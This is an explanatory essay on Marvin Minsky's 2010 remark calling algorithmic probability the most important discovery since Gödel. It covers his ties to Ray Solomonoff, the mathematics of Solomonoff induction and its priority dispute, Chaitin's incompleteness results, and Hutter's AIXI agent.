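# Minsky's remark that algorithmic probability was "the most important discovery since Gödel"

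## What Minsky said in June 2010 and his ties to Solomonoff

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was an American cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of the founders of artificial intelligence. He helped organise the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. For most of his career he held that a mind is a collection of many mechanisms rather than the product of one principle. Nonetheless, on stage in New York in June 2010, he called a single mathematical idea, algorithmic probability, the most important discovery since Gödel and said everybody should spend their lives working on it.

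Algorithmic probability is the chance that a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, will produce a given string of symbols from random input bits. Strings that short programs can produce are therefore more likely than strings that require long ones. Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who worked mostly on his own, published the idea in 1960 as a method of prediction. He and Minsky had been close friends since 1952.

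### The panel

Minsky spoke at *The Limits of Understanding*, a public discussion of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the World Science Festival scheduled for Friday 4 June 2010, from 8:00 to 9:30 p.m. Gödel, an Austrian logician, had published the theorem in 1931. He showed that if a set of axioms and rules is consistent, is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, and has proofs that a machine could check, then there are true statements about whole numbers that it cannot prove.

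Paul Nurse, a Nobel Prize-winning cell biologist, moderated. The panellists were Minsky; Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician and one of the independent inventors of the ideas around algorithmic probability; the philosopher and novelist Rebecca Newberger Goldstein; and the astrophysicist Mario Livio. In *World Science Festival* (2010), a report for *Discover* magazine, Jennifer Barone described a packed house and a conversation that jumped from Gödel's proof to evolution and the nature of consciousness, until Nurse said he was giving up on controlling it.

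Reporters picked up on Minsky's argument that consciousness is a catch-all word for 26 distinct problems that philosophers and psychologists do not fully understand. According to Stuart and Elert (2010), in *World Science Festival*, a report for the website ScriptPhD, he told the philosopher Goldstein that these separate problems had been "dumped into the same trash basket". He compared this to Galileo's use of one word for both velocity and momentum, which made a problem look very hard until somebody split the word in two. Minsky, who closed the evening by praising algorithmic probability as a theory of prediction, did not expect a single theory to explain consciousness.

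### The remark

*Algorithmic Information Forecastability* (Amigo, Díaz-Pachón and colleagues, 2023), a technical paper about how far anyone can forecast a given body of data, opens with the fullest transcription. The wording quoted here comes from that paper and has not been checked against the recording. It contains an ellipsis, so some words may be missing. The paper's reference dates the festival's online video to 2014, four years after the event.

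Minsky began by saying that "the most important discovery since Gödel" seemed to him to be the one made by Chaitin, Solomonoff and the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. He described it as "a fundamental new theory of how to make predictions" from past experience, called it beautiful and said that everybody should learn it.

Minsky seems to have been ranking algorithmic probability within one line of work, the study of what formal systems and machines can and cannot do. The panel had just spent an hour and a half on Gödel, and Chaitin later remembered Minsky as saying that this approach to prediction was the decisive step forward *from* Gödel. Taken literally, the remark puts algorithmic probability above every discovery after 1931, including the structure of DNA and Alan Turing's universal machine, without which nobody could state the theory. The narrower claim is still high praise,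 but a reasonable person could hold it.

Minsky then cautioned that nobody can calculate what the theory predicts, because doing so "requires an infinite amount of work". This is loose but fair. The exact probability of a string is the sum of contributions from every program that produces it. Finding all of those programs would require running every possible program, and some never finish. Turing proved in 1936 that no general test can identify the ones that run for ever. Such a quantity is called incomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it exactly, however long it runs.

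Minsky then said it "should be possible to make practical approximations" to the theory, and that these would give "better predictions than anything we have today". He named no method, kind of data or date, but he was comparing the approximations with what existed in June 2010, so this forecast is the only part of his remark that later events can support or undermine.

He finished with the exhortation, telling people to study the subject thoroughly and then "spend the rest of their lives working on it". It is easy to hear this as a call to study the beautiful theory. In the transcription, though, the sentence follows directly on the forecast, and the thing to work on is the practical approximations. Chaitin understood it that way too. (The shortened version on the web page *Algorithmic Information Theory*, kept by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, drops the caveat and the forecast, and the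 exhortation then seems to be about the theory itself.)

### How people received it

Hardly anyone seems to have noticed the remark at the time. Stuart and Elert published their account on 6 June and Barone published hers on 8 June. Both reported Minsky's comments on consciousness and a joke of Chaitin's, but neither mentioned the remark. The video's chapter list has fourteen headings, from Nurse's introduction to the difficulty of finding good mathematics, and none is about prediction or probability.

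The two reports also word Chaitin's joke differently, though both reporters heard it in the same room. In Barone's version, eighty years later "we still don't know what the hell Gödel proved". Stuart and Elert's version has "understand" instead of "know" and omits "the hell". Anyone whose argument depends on a single word of Minsky's should therefore check the recording first.

Chaitin recalled in 2021 that the remark came at the very end of the panel and surprised him. He was talking to the engineer Robert J. Marks for Mind Matters' *How did Ray Solomonoff Kickstart Algorithmic Information Theory?* His summary has the same points in the same order as the transcription: the step beyond Gödel, the infinite amount of computing, the good approximations that Minsky suspected must exist, and the need for people to work on them. This is decent corroboration, but the two sources are not fully independent,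 because Marks is also a co-author of the 2023 paper.

Chaitin mistakenly placed the panel about a year before Minsky's death. Minsky died in January 2016, more than five years after it. Perhaps Chaitin was thinking of the video's date, 2014, which is much closer. The mistake matters a little because it makes the remark seem close to a final statement. Minsky was 82 when he made it, and he continued to talk about Solomonoff's work, in comments that make his view of it less straightforward.

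### The friendship

Solomonoff had died at 83 on 7 December 2009, six months before the panel. His widow, Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, traces the friendship to a conference in 1952, when Solomonoff had a job in New York. He soon began to visit Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Minsky lived, frequently. Minsky and the mathematician John McCarthy, who later coined the term "artificial intelligence", introduced him there to Turing machines. Solomonoff wrote long afterwards that this had been "a real revelation". He had understood formal logic and the limits that Gödel's theorems impose only poorly until he could think of them as facts about machines. Eight years later he built algorithmic probability on the universal Turing machine, so Minsky made a small contribution to the discovery that he later ranked next to Gödel's.

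The two men stayed close. When Minsky and his fellow organisers were choosing people for the Dartmouth workshop, he recommended Solomonoff as a "best buy", partly because Solomonoff filled notebooks with careful summaries of everyone's ideas, including ones he disagreed with. Solomonoff's wife, Grace Solomonoff, reports in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* that he, Minsky and McCarthy were the only people who stayed for the full eight weeks. Her 2010 obituary of him, *Ray Solomonoff (1926-2009)*, mentions that he once made Minsky a clock as a present, labelled "HURRY", that ran very fast.

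Before the Dartmouth workshop, Minsky had been trying to get networks of artificial neurons to learn. During the workshop Solomonoff wrote "An Inductive Inference Machine", about a machine that would learn from examples by combining symbols and scoring the combinations by how well they had predicted so far. He and Minsky discussed it many times that summer. In a memorial note of March 2010, Minsky recalled that none of his theories about neural networks had seemed likely to lead to "high-level kinds of idea", and that Solomonoff's scheme "completely replaced my older approach". He credited the scheme with starting many of the later steps towards artificial intelligence.

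The praise in the memorial note is generous, but it is for a 1956 design for a learning program. Algorithmic probability, the theory Minsky praised on stage three months later, came in 1960 and is a general definition of probability.

### How seriously he meant it

The remark could be read as a farewell to a friend, mainly because Solomonoff had died so recently. The wording gives this reading little support. In the version that Amigo and colleagues print, Minsky mentions neither the death nor the friendship, and he names Chaitin before Solomonoff. Chaitin was on stage with him, so if Minsky was partly being courteous, some of that courtesy was probably meant for Chaitin.

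A better reason to take the praise seriously is that Minsky had known the theory for fifty years and had spoken well of it from the start. In a long survey of artificial intelligence published in 1961, he discussed the problem of a machine that must work out the laws of its surroundings from experience. The only approach he covered was Solomonoff's, which looked most promising to him at the time. Most of that discussion concerned Solomonoff's work on discovering grammars. But Minsky also described the new theory, then less than a year old, in which one considers all the programs that would produce the data so far, weights them, perhaps by length, and sees how they continue. He cautioned that the prediction might depend on which computer one chose, and it was not yet clear to him what form a proof of independence would take.

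Solomonoff proved in a report of November 1960 that the choice of machine makes only a limited difference. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, note that Minsky featured this result prominently in a symposium report the following April. They also say that Solomonoff's publications were little noticed until Kolmogorov began to cite them in 1968. Minsky was one of the few people who saw early that the theory mattered.

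Minsky had also tried to explore all possible computing processes himself, by writing down Turing machines one after another and watching what each of them did. He described the attempt in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (Minsky, 1985). He and his student Daniel Bobrow got through the first few thousand machines. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most were soon repeating themselves. The few that did something interesting all did a kind of counting, repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. From this Minsky drew what he called the sparseness principle, that when relatively simple processes produce two similar things, the two will tend to be identical. He concluded that aliens who search through simple ideas will arrive at our arithmetic.

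Algorithmic probability is also based on what all possible programs produce, with the most weight given to short ones. In his experiment, Minsky had examined a tiny fraction of those programs and found very few distinct behaviours among them. This may be part of why the theory appealed to him, though he used the experiment to argue about which ideas different minds would share, rather than about prediction.

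In the same essay, Minsky was far from treating algorithmic probability as central to his subject. The essay opens with the limits of space, time and materials that every problem-solver faces, which algorithmic probability ignores because it needs infinite work. It lists seven ingredients that any intelligence would need, including subgoals, memories, planning and the economical use of scarce resources. As the most general way of solving problems, Minsky chose the General Problem Solver, a scheme developed by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon in the late 1950s that works towards a goal by replacing each difficulty with lesser ones. He wrote that "none seems on the horizon" of other ideas of comparable power, although algorithmic probability was then twenty-five years old. This does not flatly contradict his 2010 remark, because prediction and problem-solving are different tasks, but he might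 have included algorithmic probability here if he already thought it the most important discovery since Gödel.

Minsky had long distrusted single principles. After Solomonoff's first talk at Dartmouth, on 10 July 1956, Minsky said he would be happy to add many ad hoc mechanisms to the scheme if they proved useful. Solomonoff, according to his notes, very much disagreed. In the 1961 survey, a few pages before his kind words about Solomonoff, Minsky wrote that every simple, unitary idea of how to build an intelligent machine would fail sharply once the problems became even modestly hard.

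Some of Solomonoff's admirers remember Minsky mainly as an obstacle. The best known is Hutter, who devised AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that predicts by Solomonoff's method and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), published less than two years after the panel, Hutter wrote that Solomonoff and a few others argued early on for learning from data by means of probability, but "couldn't compete with the soon dominating figures such as Marvin Minsky", who wanted to found the field on symbols and logic. Hutter is right about which side Minsky took, but he adds that his paragraph is only a caricature of the history. It omits that Minsky publicised Solomonoff's theory when almost nobody else did, and that, by Minsky's own account, Solomonoff had turned him towards symbols in the first place.

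When Chaitin told Mind Matters that Minsky "likes to be provocative", he was introducing Minsky's advice that everybody should work on approximations. People could use the phrase to dismiss the whole remark, but when Chaitin recalls the praise, he says that it surprised him and does not suggest that Minsky was teasing.

The best evidence on this point is what Minsky said a year later, in 2011, when he discussed the Dartmouth paper with Grace Solomonoff, her nephew Alex and several old colleagues. Grace Solomonoff quotes him at length. He praised the theory as warmly as he had in New York, saying that it solved many philosophical problems and had more or less ended 3000 years of speculation about what meaning and information are. Then he added, "But I'm not sure that it's a good line to pursue." He said this to Solomonoff's family, when it would have been easier to say nothing. He also complained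 that the return to statistical learning since the 1980s had taken artificial intelligence back to the sort of thing Pavlov was doing between 1900 and 1920.

That doubt is hard to reconcile with telling everybody to give their lives to the work. Minsky could have changed his mind within a year, or he could have meant in 2011 that the pure theory was a poor line of research and the approximations a good one, though he did not draw that distinction. The simpler explanation is that he believed the praise, which fits what he said in 1961 and again in 2011, and that the exhortation was a rhetorical flourish at the end of a long evening. The forecast is harder to interpret, but it belongs with the exhortation, since working on approximations would make little sense if they could not succeed. Minsky's doubts in 2011 weaken both.

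He did suggest that people read the 1956 paper, which he wanted to see republished "as a tour de force". Gács and Vitányi write in the closing footnote of their obituary of Solomonoff that Minsky thought the pattern-recognition methods in that early work still had practical potential and that nobody had given them the attention they deserved.

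## How algorithmic probability makes predictions, and who discovered it

A fair coin produces any particular sequence of 100 bits, including 100 ones, with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. But nobody who saw 100 ones would still believe the coin was fair, because a simple process that prints ones is a far likelier explanation. Laplace noticed this in about 1800 (Hutter, Legg and Vitányi, 2007, *Algorithmic probability*), but he had no way to measure how simple a process is. Solomonoff measured it by the length of a computer program.

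He needed such a measure because Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise the probability of a hypothesis when data arrive, requires a prior but does not supply one. The prior is the hypothesis's probability before any data. The rule multiplies it by how probable the hypothesis makes the data, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solomonoff had studied in Chicago under the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to derive probabilities from logic alone, and he wanted a prior that would cover any hypothesis.

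### From programs to predictions

Algorithmic probability represents data as a string of 0s and 1s. A hypothesis is a program that makes a universal Turing machine print a string beginning with those data. Each program's weight is the probability of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a 5-bit program has a weight of 2⁻⁵, or 1 in 32, and a 9-bit program has a weight of 2⁻⁹, or 1 in 512.

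The algorithmic probability of the data is the sum of these weights:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

Here x is the data so far, p is a program, and ℓ(p) is its length in bits. The sign Σ means to add up the terms for every program p that makes the chosen universal machine, U, print a string that begins with x. The program may go on printing after x, which makes prediction possible.

If a program already prints x, longer programs that only add bits to the end of it do not count separately, since that would count the same coin tosses twice. Without some such rule, the weights can add up to infinity. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, each with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each length adds 1 to the total. Solomonoff encountered this problem in his 1960 report and, as Gács and Vitányi explain, dealt with it by using an ad hoc factor that reduced the weights of longer strings.

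The probability that y comes next, after x, is a ratio of two such sums:

M(xy) / M(x)

This is the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs whose output continues with y.

Suppose the data are 0101 and only three programs fit them. (The lengths are invented, and a real machine would have infinitely many programs that fit.)

| Program | Length | Weight | Next bit after 0101 | Next bit after 01010 |
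|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 | 5 bits | 16/512 | 0 | 1 |
| 0101, then all 1s | 9 bits | 1/512 | 1 | ruled out |
| 0101, then all 0s | 9 bits | 1/512 | 0 | 0 |

The three programs' weights are in the ratio 16 to 1 to 1. Two of the programs continue with 0, and together they have 17 of the 18 parts of the weight, so the next bit is 0 with probability 17/18. If the next bit is 0, "0101, then all 1s" is ruled out. "Repeat 01" then has 16 of the remaining 17 parts, so the bit after that is 1 with probability 16/17.

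If that 1 appears too, only "repeat 01" still fits the data, so the toy example predicts the next bit with certainty. The full theory is never certain, because there is always a longer program, such as "010101, then all 0s", that fits the data so far and then breaks the pattern.

A program can also keep reading random input bits and copy them to its output, so that it behaves like a fair coin. A slightly more complex program can behave like a biased coin or any other chance process whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Algorithmic probability therefore amounts to a weighted average over probabilistic theories as well as fixed patterns like the ones in the table.

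### Occam and Epicurus

Solomonoff at first considered only the shortest description of a sequence. In a passage of his 1960 report that Grace Solomonoff quotes, he gives a sequence the probability 2⁻ᴺ if its shortest description has N binary digits. This is a numerical version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation. Later in the report he notes that a sequence may have several descriptions, and proposes that "each of these methods should be given some weight". This is close to the Greek philosopher Epicurus's rule of keeping every explanation consistent with the evidence.

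The sum keeps every program that fits and gives long ones little weight, so it follows both rules even though one seems to discard what the other keeps. In the toy example, somebody who used only the shortest program would predict 0 with certainty after 0101 and have nothing to fall back on if a 1 came. The whole sum would have given that 1 a probability of 1/18.

Solomonoff's scheme also treats all programs of the same length alike. Gács and Vitányi see this as a revival of Laplace's principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing favours one over another. Critics have often objected that it is unclear which possibilities the principle should treat as equal. Solomonoff applied it to programs rather than to outcomes.

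### How fast the predictions improve

None of this shows that the predictions are any good. The main evidence that they are is a theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978.

Suppose that some process generates the data, that it gives each next bit a definite probability, and that a program could calculate those probabilities. Call the process μ. At every step, take the probability that M gives to a 1, subtract the true probability, and square the difference. The expected total of these squares, over an infinite run of predictions, is at most

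K(μ) × (ln 2) / 2

where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates μ's probabilities, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Each bit of complexity in the source adds about 0.35 to the ceiling.

For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the total squared error stays below about 34.7, however long the sequence runs. A prediction that is off by 0.1 (60% instead of 70%, say) adds 0.01 to the total, so on average fewer than 3,500 predictions can be that far off. Solomonoff (2013), in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, which first appeared in 1986, contrasts this with conventional statistics, where the total error keeps growing in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. He adds that the usual statistical models contain parameters with infinitely many digits, such as the exact bias of a coin, and that his theorem needs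 modifying to cover such models.

It is easiest to see why the theorem holds when the source involves no chance. A mistake here means that M gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the surviving weight, because at least that much belongs to programs that got the bit wrong or printed nothing more. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the weight of the source's own program, which always survives. The weight can therefore halve at most 100 times, so M can make at most 100 mistakes.

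The general proof also depends on M never falling below a fixed fraction of the true probability. The same reasoning works for any list of hypotheses, including lists short enough to use in practice. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) suggests averaging the forecasts of 1,000 commercial programs for predicting the stock market. If the programs have equal weights and one of them is exactly right, the total squared error is at most about 3.5, and a computer can do the whole calculation.

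Vitányi's *Ray Solomonoff, Founding Father of Algorithmic Information Theory* describes a sequence whose even bits are the binary digits of π and whose odd bits are random. M eventually predicts the digits of π almost with certainty, while its probabilities for the random bits approach one half.

However, the theorem limits only the total error, not when errors occur, so a source that prints a million 0s and then switches to 1s can still cause a large error at the switch. It also gives no bound if no program can calculate the source's probabilities. A 100-bit description is also very short. For a source that takes a billion bits to describe, the bound is about 347 million. Since no single squared error can exceed 1, the theorem then rules out nothing until the data are longer than 347 million bits.

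### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Before he found his theory, Solomonoff worried that one could pack any data into a single bit by defining a machine on which that bit means "print these data".

The invariance theorem limits the damage. A universal machine can imitate any other machine T if it first reads a program that describes T. If that description takes c bits, then any program for T works on the universal machine at a cost of c extra bits, and

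M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_T(x)

for every string x. When both machines are universal the same holds in the other direction, with its own constant. The lengths of the shortest programs on the two machines therefore never differ by more than a fixed number of bits, no matter what the data are. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, likens the choice of machine to choosing a standard of measurement.

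If c is 50, a change of machine raises the error ceiling for the 100-bit source from 34.7 to at most 52. That hardly matters with a lot of data. But 50 bits is also a factor of about 10¹⁵ in probability, enough to reverse the prediction in the toy example. On a machine with a very short instruction for "0101, then all 1s", the favoured next bit would be 1. The theorem shows that the constant exists, but not that it is small, and critics of the theory have pressed this point.

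### Why nobody can calculate the exact value

One can approximate M(x) by running the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on. Whenever a program's output begins with x, one adds its weight to a running total, unless the program is a longer version of one already counted. The total never decreases, and it gets arbitrarily close to M(x).

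But nobody can tell how close it is, because a program that has printed nothing so far may still print x, and by Turing's result on the halting problem no general test can rule that out. In the toy example, suppose a 3-bit program has been running all along without printing anything. Its weight is 64/512, more than three times that of the other three programs together. If it then printed 0101 followed by 1s, the probability of a 1 would rise from 1/18 (about 6%) to 65/82 (about 79%).

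Predictions are harder to approximate than M itself. Partial totals for M(x) approach its true value from below, so each one is a guaranteed minimum. A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so it can rise or fall as either grows. Solomonoff made the same point about the search for patterns, saying that however long we have looked for a regularity in some data, we can never be sure that we wouldn't find one "if we looked for 10 minutes more".

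Another, smaller problem is that some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 coming next can add up to less than one. Solomonoff rescaled them to add up to one. Others objected that estimates of the rescaled probabilities no longer approach the true values from below, and he had a long technical argument about it with the mathematicians Leonid Levin and Robert Solovay.

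No program can calculate M exactly, even by a cleverer method than running all the programs. Suppose one could. Then another program could use it to find which bit has the higher probability under M at each step, and print the opposite bit. Since a program generates the resulting sequence, the convergence theorem implies that M must soon predict it well. But M's prediction is wrong at every step, which is a contradiction.

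The same trick defeats any predictor that a computer can run, since there is always some simple sequence that it gets wrong forever. Solomonoff correctly concluded that no computable method can find every pattern, and he liked to say that incomputability was "not a bug, it's a feature!" But people who need forecasts can't run an incomputable method, which is why Minsky's hopes rested on approximations.

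### Whose discovery it was

Minsky credited algorithmic probability to "Chaitin, Solomonoff, and Kolmogorov". The publication record gives a different order.

Solomonoff issued his theory in February 1960 as a report of the Zator Company, a small research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, funded mostly by the military. He revised it that November, and copies went to every Air Force contractor with even a vague interest in the subject. In 1964 he published a longer account in a journal. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) presents several models of prediction, but he was not certain that they were all equivalent, and he warned readers that he had few rigorous results.

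Kolmogorov, by contrast, wanted to know what it means for a particular string to be random. Ordinary probability theory cannot answer this, because it gives 100 ones the same chance as any other sequence of 100 fair coin tosses. His answer, published in 1965, was that a string is random if no program much shorter than the string can print it. The length of the shortest program that prints a string is now called its Kolmogorov complexity. Kolmogorov wrote that he had reached his conclusions in 1963 and 1964, before he knew of Solomonoff's work, and he called the two discoveries independent and simultaneous. They seem to have been independent, but Solomonoff's was earlier. Gács and Vitányi place Kolmogorov's first Moscow seminars on the subject around 1961, before the dates he gave, but Solomonoff's report was already out by then.

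Chaitin, like Kolmogorov, came to program length through randomness. Gács and Vitányi call him the third inventor because of a definition at the end of a 1969 paper.

The theory in its modern form owes at least as much to Levin, whom Minsky left out. Levin was a young student of these questions in Moscow when Kolmogorov told him about Solomonoff's work, which he found hard to digest because it was informal. In a 1970 paper with Alexander Zvonkin, he made the universal distribution rigorous and showed that it stays above a fixed fraction of every other distribution of its kind. Solomonoff's convergence theorem depends on that result, and he credits Levin with it in the summary of his 1978 paper, reprinted in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*.

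Levin also connected the two lines of work. Let m(x) be the probability that a random program prints x and then stops, and let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that does so. His coding theorem of 1974 states that

−log₂ m(x) = K(x) + a constant

where the constant may be positive or negative but stays within a limit that is the same for all strings. In other words, all the longer programs for a string, taken together, can never outweigh the shortest one by more than a fixed factor. Solomonoff's probability and Kolmogorov's program length are therefore nearly the same quantity on two different scales.

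The coding theorem is the best defence of Minsky's joint attribution. But on stage he described the discovery as a new theory of how to make predictions, and that theory was Solomonoff's. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, even calls Kolmogorov complexity a "side product" of Solomonoff's approach to induction. Minsky may simply have been naming the founders of the whole field, and his list is the usual one.

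### The connection with Gödel

Chaitin's contribution matters more to the "since Gödel" part of Minsky's remark. In his 1974 paper, he treated a set of axioms as a program that prints theorems, and asked how much one can prove from axioms of a given length.

Most strings are complex because there are too few short programs to produce them all. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself. Yet Chaitin showed that n bits of axioms, if they prove nothing false about complexity, cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than n + c, where c is a constant that does not depend on the axioms. Someone with 10,000 bits of axioms could generate a million random bits and be almost certain that no short program produces them, but could not prove it from those axioms.

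The proof adapts an old paradox about "the least natural number that can't be defined" in fewer than a given number of characters, a phrase that itself seems to define the number in fewer characters than that. The proof uses a program that contains the axioms and works through all their consequences, looking for a proof that some string has a complexity greater than the program's own length. If the program found one, it would print the string. A program of that length would then have printed the string, so the theorem would be false. If the axioms prove no falsehoods of this kind, the search never succeeds. The program is only c bits longer than the axioms, so the axioms can't prove that any string's complexity exceeds their own length by more than c bits.

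Chaitin thought mathematicians had largely ignored Gödel's theorem because Gödel's examples of unprovable truths seemed like oddities. Chaitin's version has infinitely many examples, and they are ordinary statements about ordinary strings. He concluded that mathematicians should be more willing to adopt new axioms based on evidence, as physicists do, and pointed out that number theorists already relied on the Riemann hypothesis, though it was unproved.

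His other link to Gödel is the halting probability, Ω, the chance that a randomly chosen program eventually stops. Ω is the sum of the algorithmic probabilities m(x) over all strings x. Anyone who knew its first n binary digits could work out which programs of up to n bits stop. They would run all programs in parallel, adding up the weights of those that stop, until the total matched the known digits. Any program of up to n bits still running at that point would never stop. But no program much shorter than n bits can produce those digits, and no set of axioms can determine many more digits of Ω than it has bits.

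The connection with Gödel therefore comes mainly from Chaitin's work, and the predictions come from Solomonoff's. Minsky was speaking at an event about Gödel, so this connection gave him a better reason than politeness to name Chaitin first.

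## How advocates of Solomonoff induction and AIXI use the remark, and the objections

Hutter heads his web page of links, *Algorithmic Information Theory*, with Minsky's remark, Occam's advice not to multiply entities unnecessarily, and Kolmogorov's view that probability theory should develop from axioms. In the Minsky quotation, ellipses replace his caveat and his forecast.

Amigo and colleagues quote nearly the whole remark and call both the enthusiasm and the cautions "spot on". They present it as a comment on machine learning, though the words they quote do not include that term, and then give their own definitions, which do not depend on the remark. Part of their funding came from the Discovery Institute's Walter Bradley Center, which Marks directs and which champions "human exceptionalism". Such a centre has no reason to leave out the point that a perfect predictor is impossible, whereas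 Hutter, who was promoting the theory, had some reason to do so.

Chaitin also kept the caveat, but he used the remark to introduce Hector Zenil, a researcher who works on computable versions of these ideas. After recalling Minsky's call for practical approximations, Chaitin told Mind Matters that, of the people he knew, Zenil had done this best. Zenil keeps a copy of the interview on his website. Others mention Minsky without quoting him. One enthusiast's forum post, for example, lists him with Hutter and Shane Legg among those who have grasped what the theory means for artificial intelligence.

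These people use the remark to tell readers that the subject matters. None of them uses it as a premise, so the case for the theory has to rest on other arguments.

### The advocates' case

The advocates' largest claim is that Solomonoff solved the problem of induction, the philosophical question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Sterkenburg (2026), a philosopher of machine learning, collects examples in the critical survey *Solomonoff Induction*. Ming Li and Vitányi write fairly cautiously in the standard textbook that the theory "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution". Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues write in a 2024 paper that it "arguably solved" the problem. *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction*, a tutorial for an internet forum, begins with a search for "an algorithm to determine truth".

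Most Bayesians regard a prior as an assumption that suits some data and not others, and that nobody can justify without further assumptions. Solomonoff offered a single prior for all sources whose probabilities a computer could calculate, with a limit on the total error for each source. His approach still assumes that the source is computable. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who quipped that, as far as he knew, nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions" as statisticians.

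The advocates have a good answer to Schervish, because a second guarantee makes no assumption about the source. Suppose a forecaster pays a penalty after each bit equal to −log₂ of the probability it gave to that bit. The penalty is 0 for a forecast that was certain and right, 1 for fifty-fifty, and about 3.3 for an outcome the forecaster thought 10% likely. Over a whole string x, the penalties add up to −log₂ of the probability that the forecaster gave to x. Now take any computable predictor, p, and let w be its weight in the average that makes up M. Then M(x) is at least w × p(x), and taking logarithms gives

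total penalty of M ≤ total penalty of p + log₂(1/w)

If p has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it can beat M by at most 100 bits in total, no matter how much data there is or where it came from. So if any computer program can predict something well, M will do nearly as well in the long run. This is the strongest argument for the theory, and it partly explains Minsky's enthusiasm.

### From prediction to action

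Solomonoff induction only makes predictions. Hutter wanted an agent that also acts, so he created AIXI by combining Solomonoff's prior with Richard Bellman's mathematics of sequential decisions.

The agent and its environment take turns for m cycles. In cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. In chess, for example, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. Hutter writes the simplest version of AIXI in one line:

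aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

It is easiest to read from the right.

- The last sum is algorithmic probability again. Here q is a program that stands in for the environment: it reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. The sum includes every q that would respond to the actions a₁ to aₘ with exactly the sequence o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. The weights, 2^(−ℓ(q)), are the same as before.
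- The square bracket is the total reward from now until the last cycle.
- Each Σ over an observation and reward runs through everything the environment might return at that point, so that the total reward counts in proportion to the weight of the programs that would produce it.
- Each max assumes that the agent will choose its best action when it gets there. The max and Σ signs alternate because actions and observations do.
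- The argmax picks the action with the highest result. AIXI takes that action, sees what happens and works everything out again.

Suppose it is the last cycle and two programs fit the past, one 5 bits long and the other 9. AIXI gives them weights of 2^-5 and 2^-9, or 16/512 and 1/512. In the 5-bit program's environment, action A earns a reward of 1 and B earns nothing. In the 9-bit program's environment, A earns nothing and B earns 20. A therefore scores 16/512 and B scores 20/512. AIXI chooses B, although the environment that rewards B is sixteen times less likely, because a large enough reward can outweigh a small probability.

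Hutter called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, putting "solution" in quotation marks because AIXI is a definition that no computer can run. He argued that it would learn any learnable task, probably better than any other unbiased agent. He cited a proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. He admitted that, "curiously", only weak results existed on how well AIXI predicts. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) call AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior" in the summary of their textbook.

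### What a famous name is worth

Minsky's opinion can only count as support for the judgement that algorithmic probability is more important than other discoveries, which has no proof. The truth of the theorems doesn't depend on his admiration, and anyone who doubts the error bounds can check the proofs.

Minsky's remark is some evidence that the theory is important. He had known the theory since 1960 and usually distrusted single principles, so his praise carries more weight than praise from somebody who built a career on the subject. This is presumably why Hutter quotes him. But anyone who takes Minsky's judgement as evidence also has to count his doubt in 2011 that this was a good line to pursue.

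### Turing and Shannon

Alan Turing's universal machine, described in 1936, is the most obvious rival for most important discovery since Gödel, and the definition of algorithmic probability relies on it. *Alan Turing and the Origins of Complexity* (2011) describes the field that Chaitin helped to found as a natural evolution of Turing's work.

That dependence alone doesn't settle the ranking. Gödel's theorem depended on formal systems that earlier logicians had built, and people still rank the theorem above those systems. A fairer test is to ask what would be missing without each discovery, and by that test Turing's machine seems easily the more important. Without it, we would have no general account of what computers can do, no proof that some problems are beyond them, and no algorithmic probability. Turing's results, Bayes' rule and the statistics in everyday use would all stand without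 algorithmic probability.

Even Chaitin, one of the three men Minsky named, has made remarks that favour computing. In *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics*, a lecture about the failure to reduce mathematical reasoning to formal rules, he called formalism the twentieth century's "biggest success". He explained that it had succeeded in programming and calculating, but failed in reasoning.

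It is harder to say whether algorithmic probability is more important than Claude Shannon's information theory, published in 1948. Shannon measured the information in a message by how improbable it was, so one needs to know the probabilities first. Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single string with no probabilities given. For a computable source, the average length of the shortest program also agrees with Shannon's measure to within a constant, and Solomonoff counted generalising information theory among the successes of his field. But engineers can calculate Shannon's quantities and use them to design codes. Chaitin started from Shannon's work. He told Mind Matters that one of his first papers, in 1970, took Shannon's diagram of a sender and a receiver and had the sender transmit the smallest program for the message.

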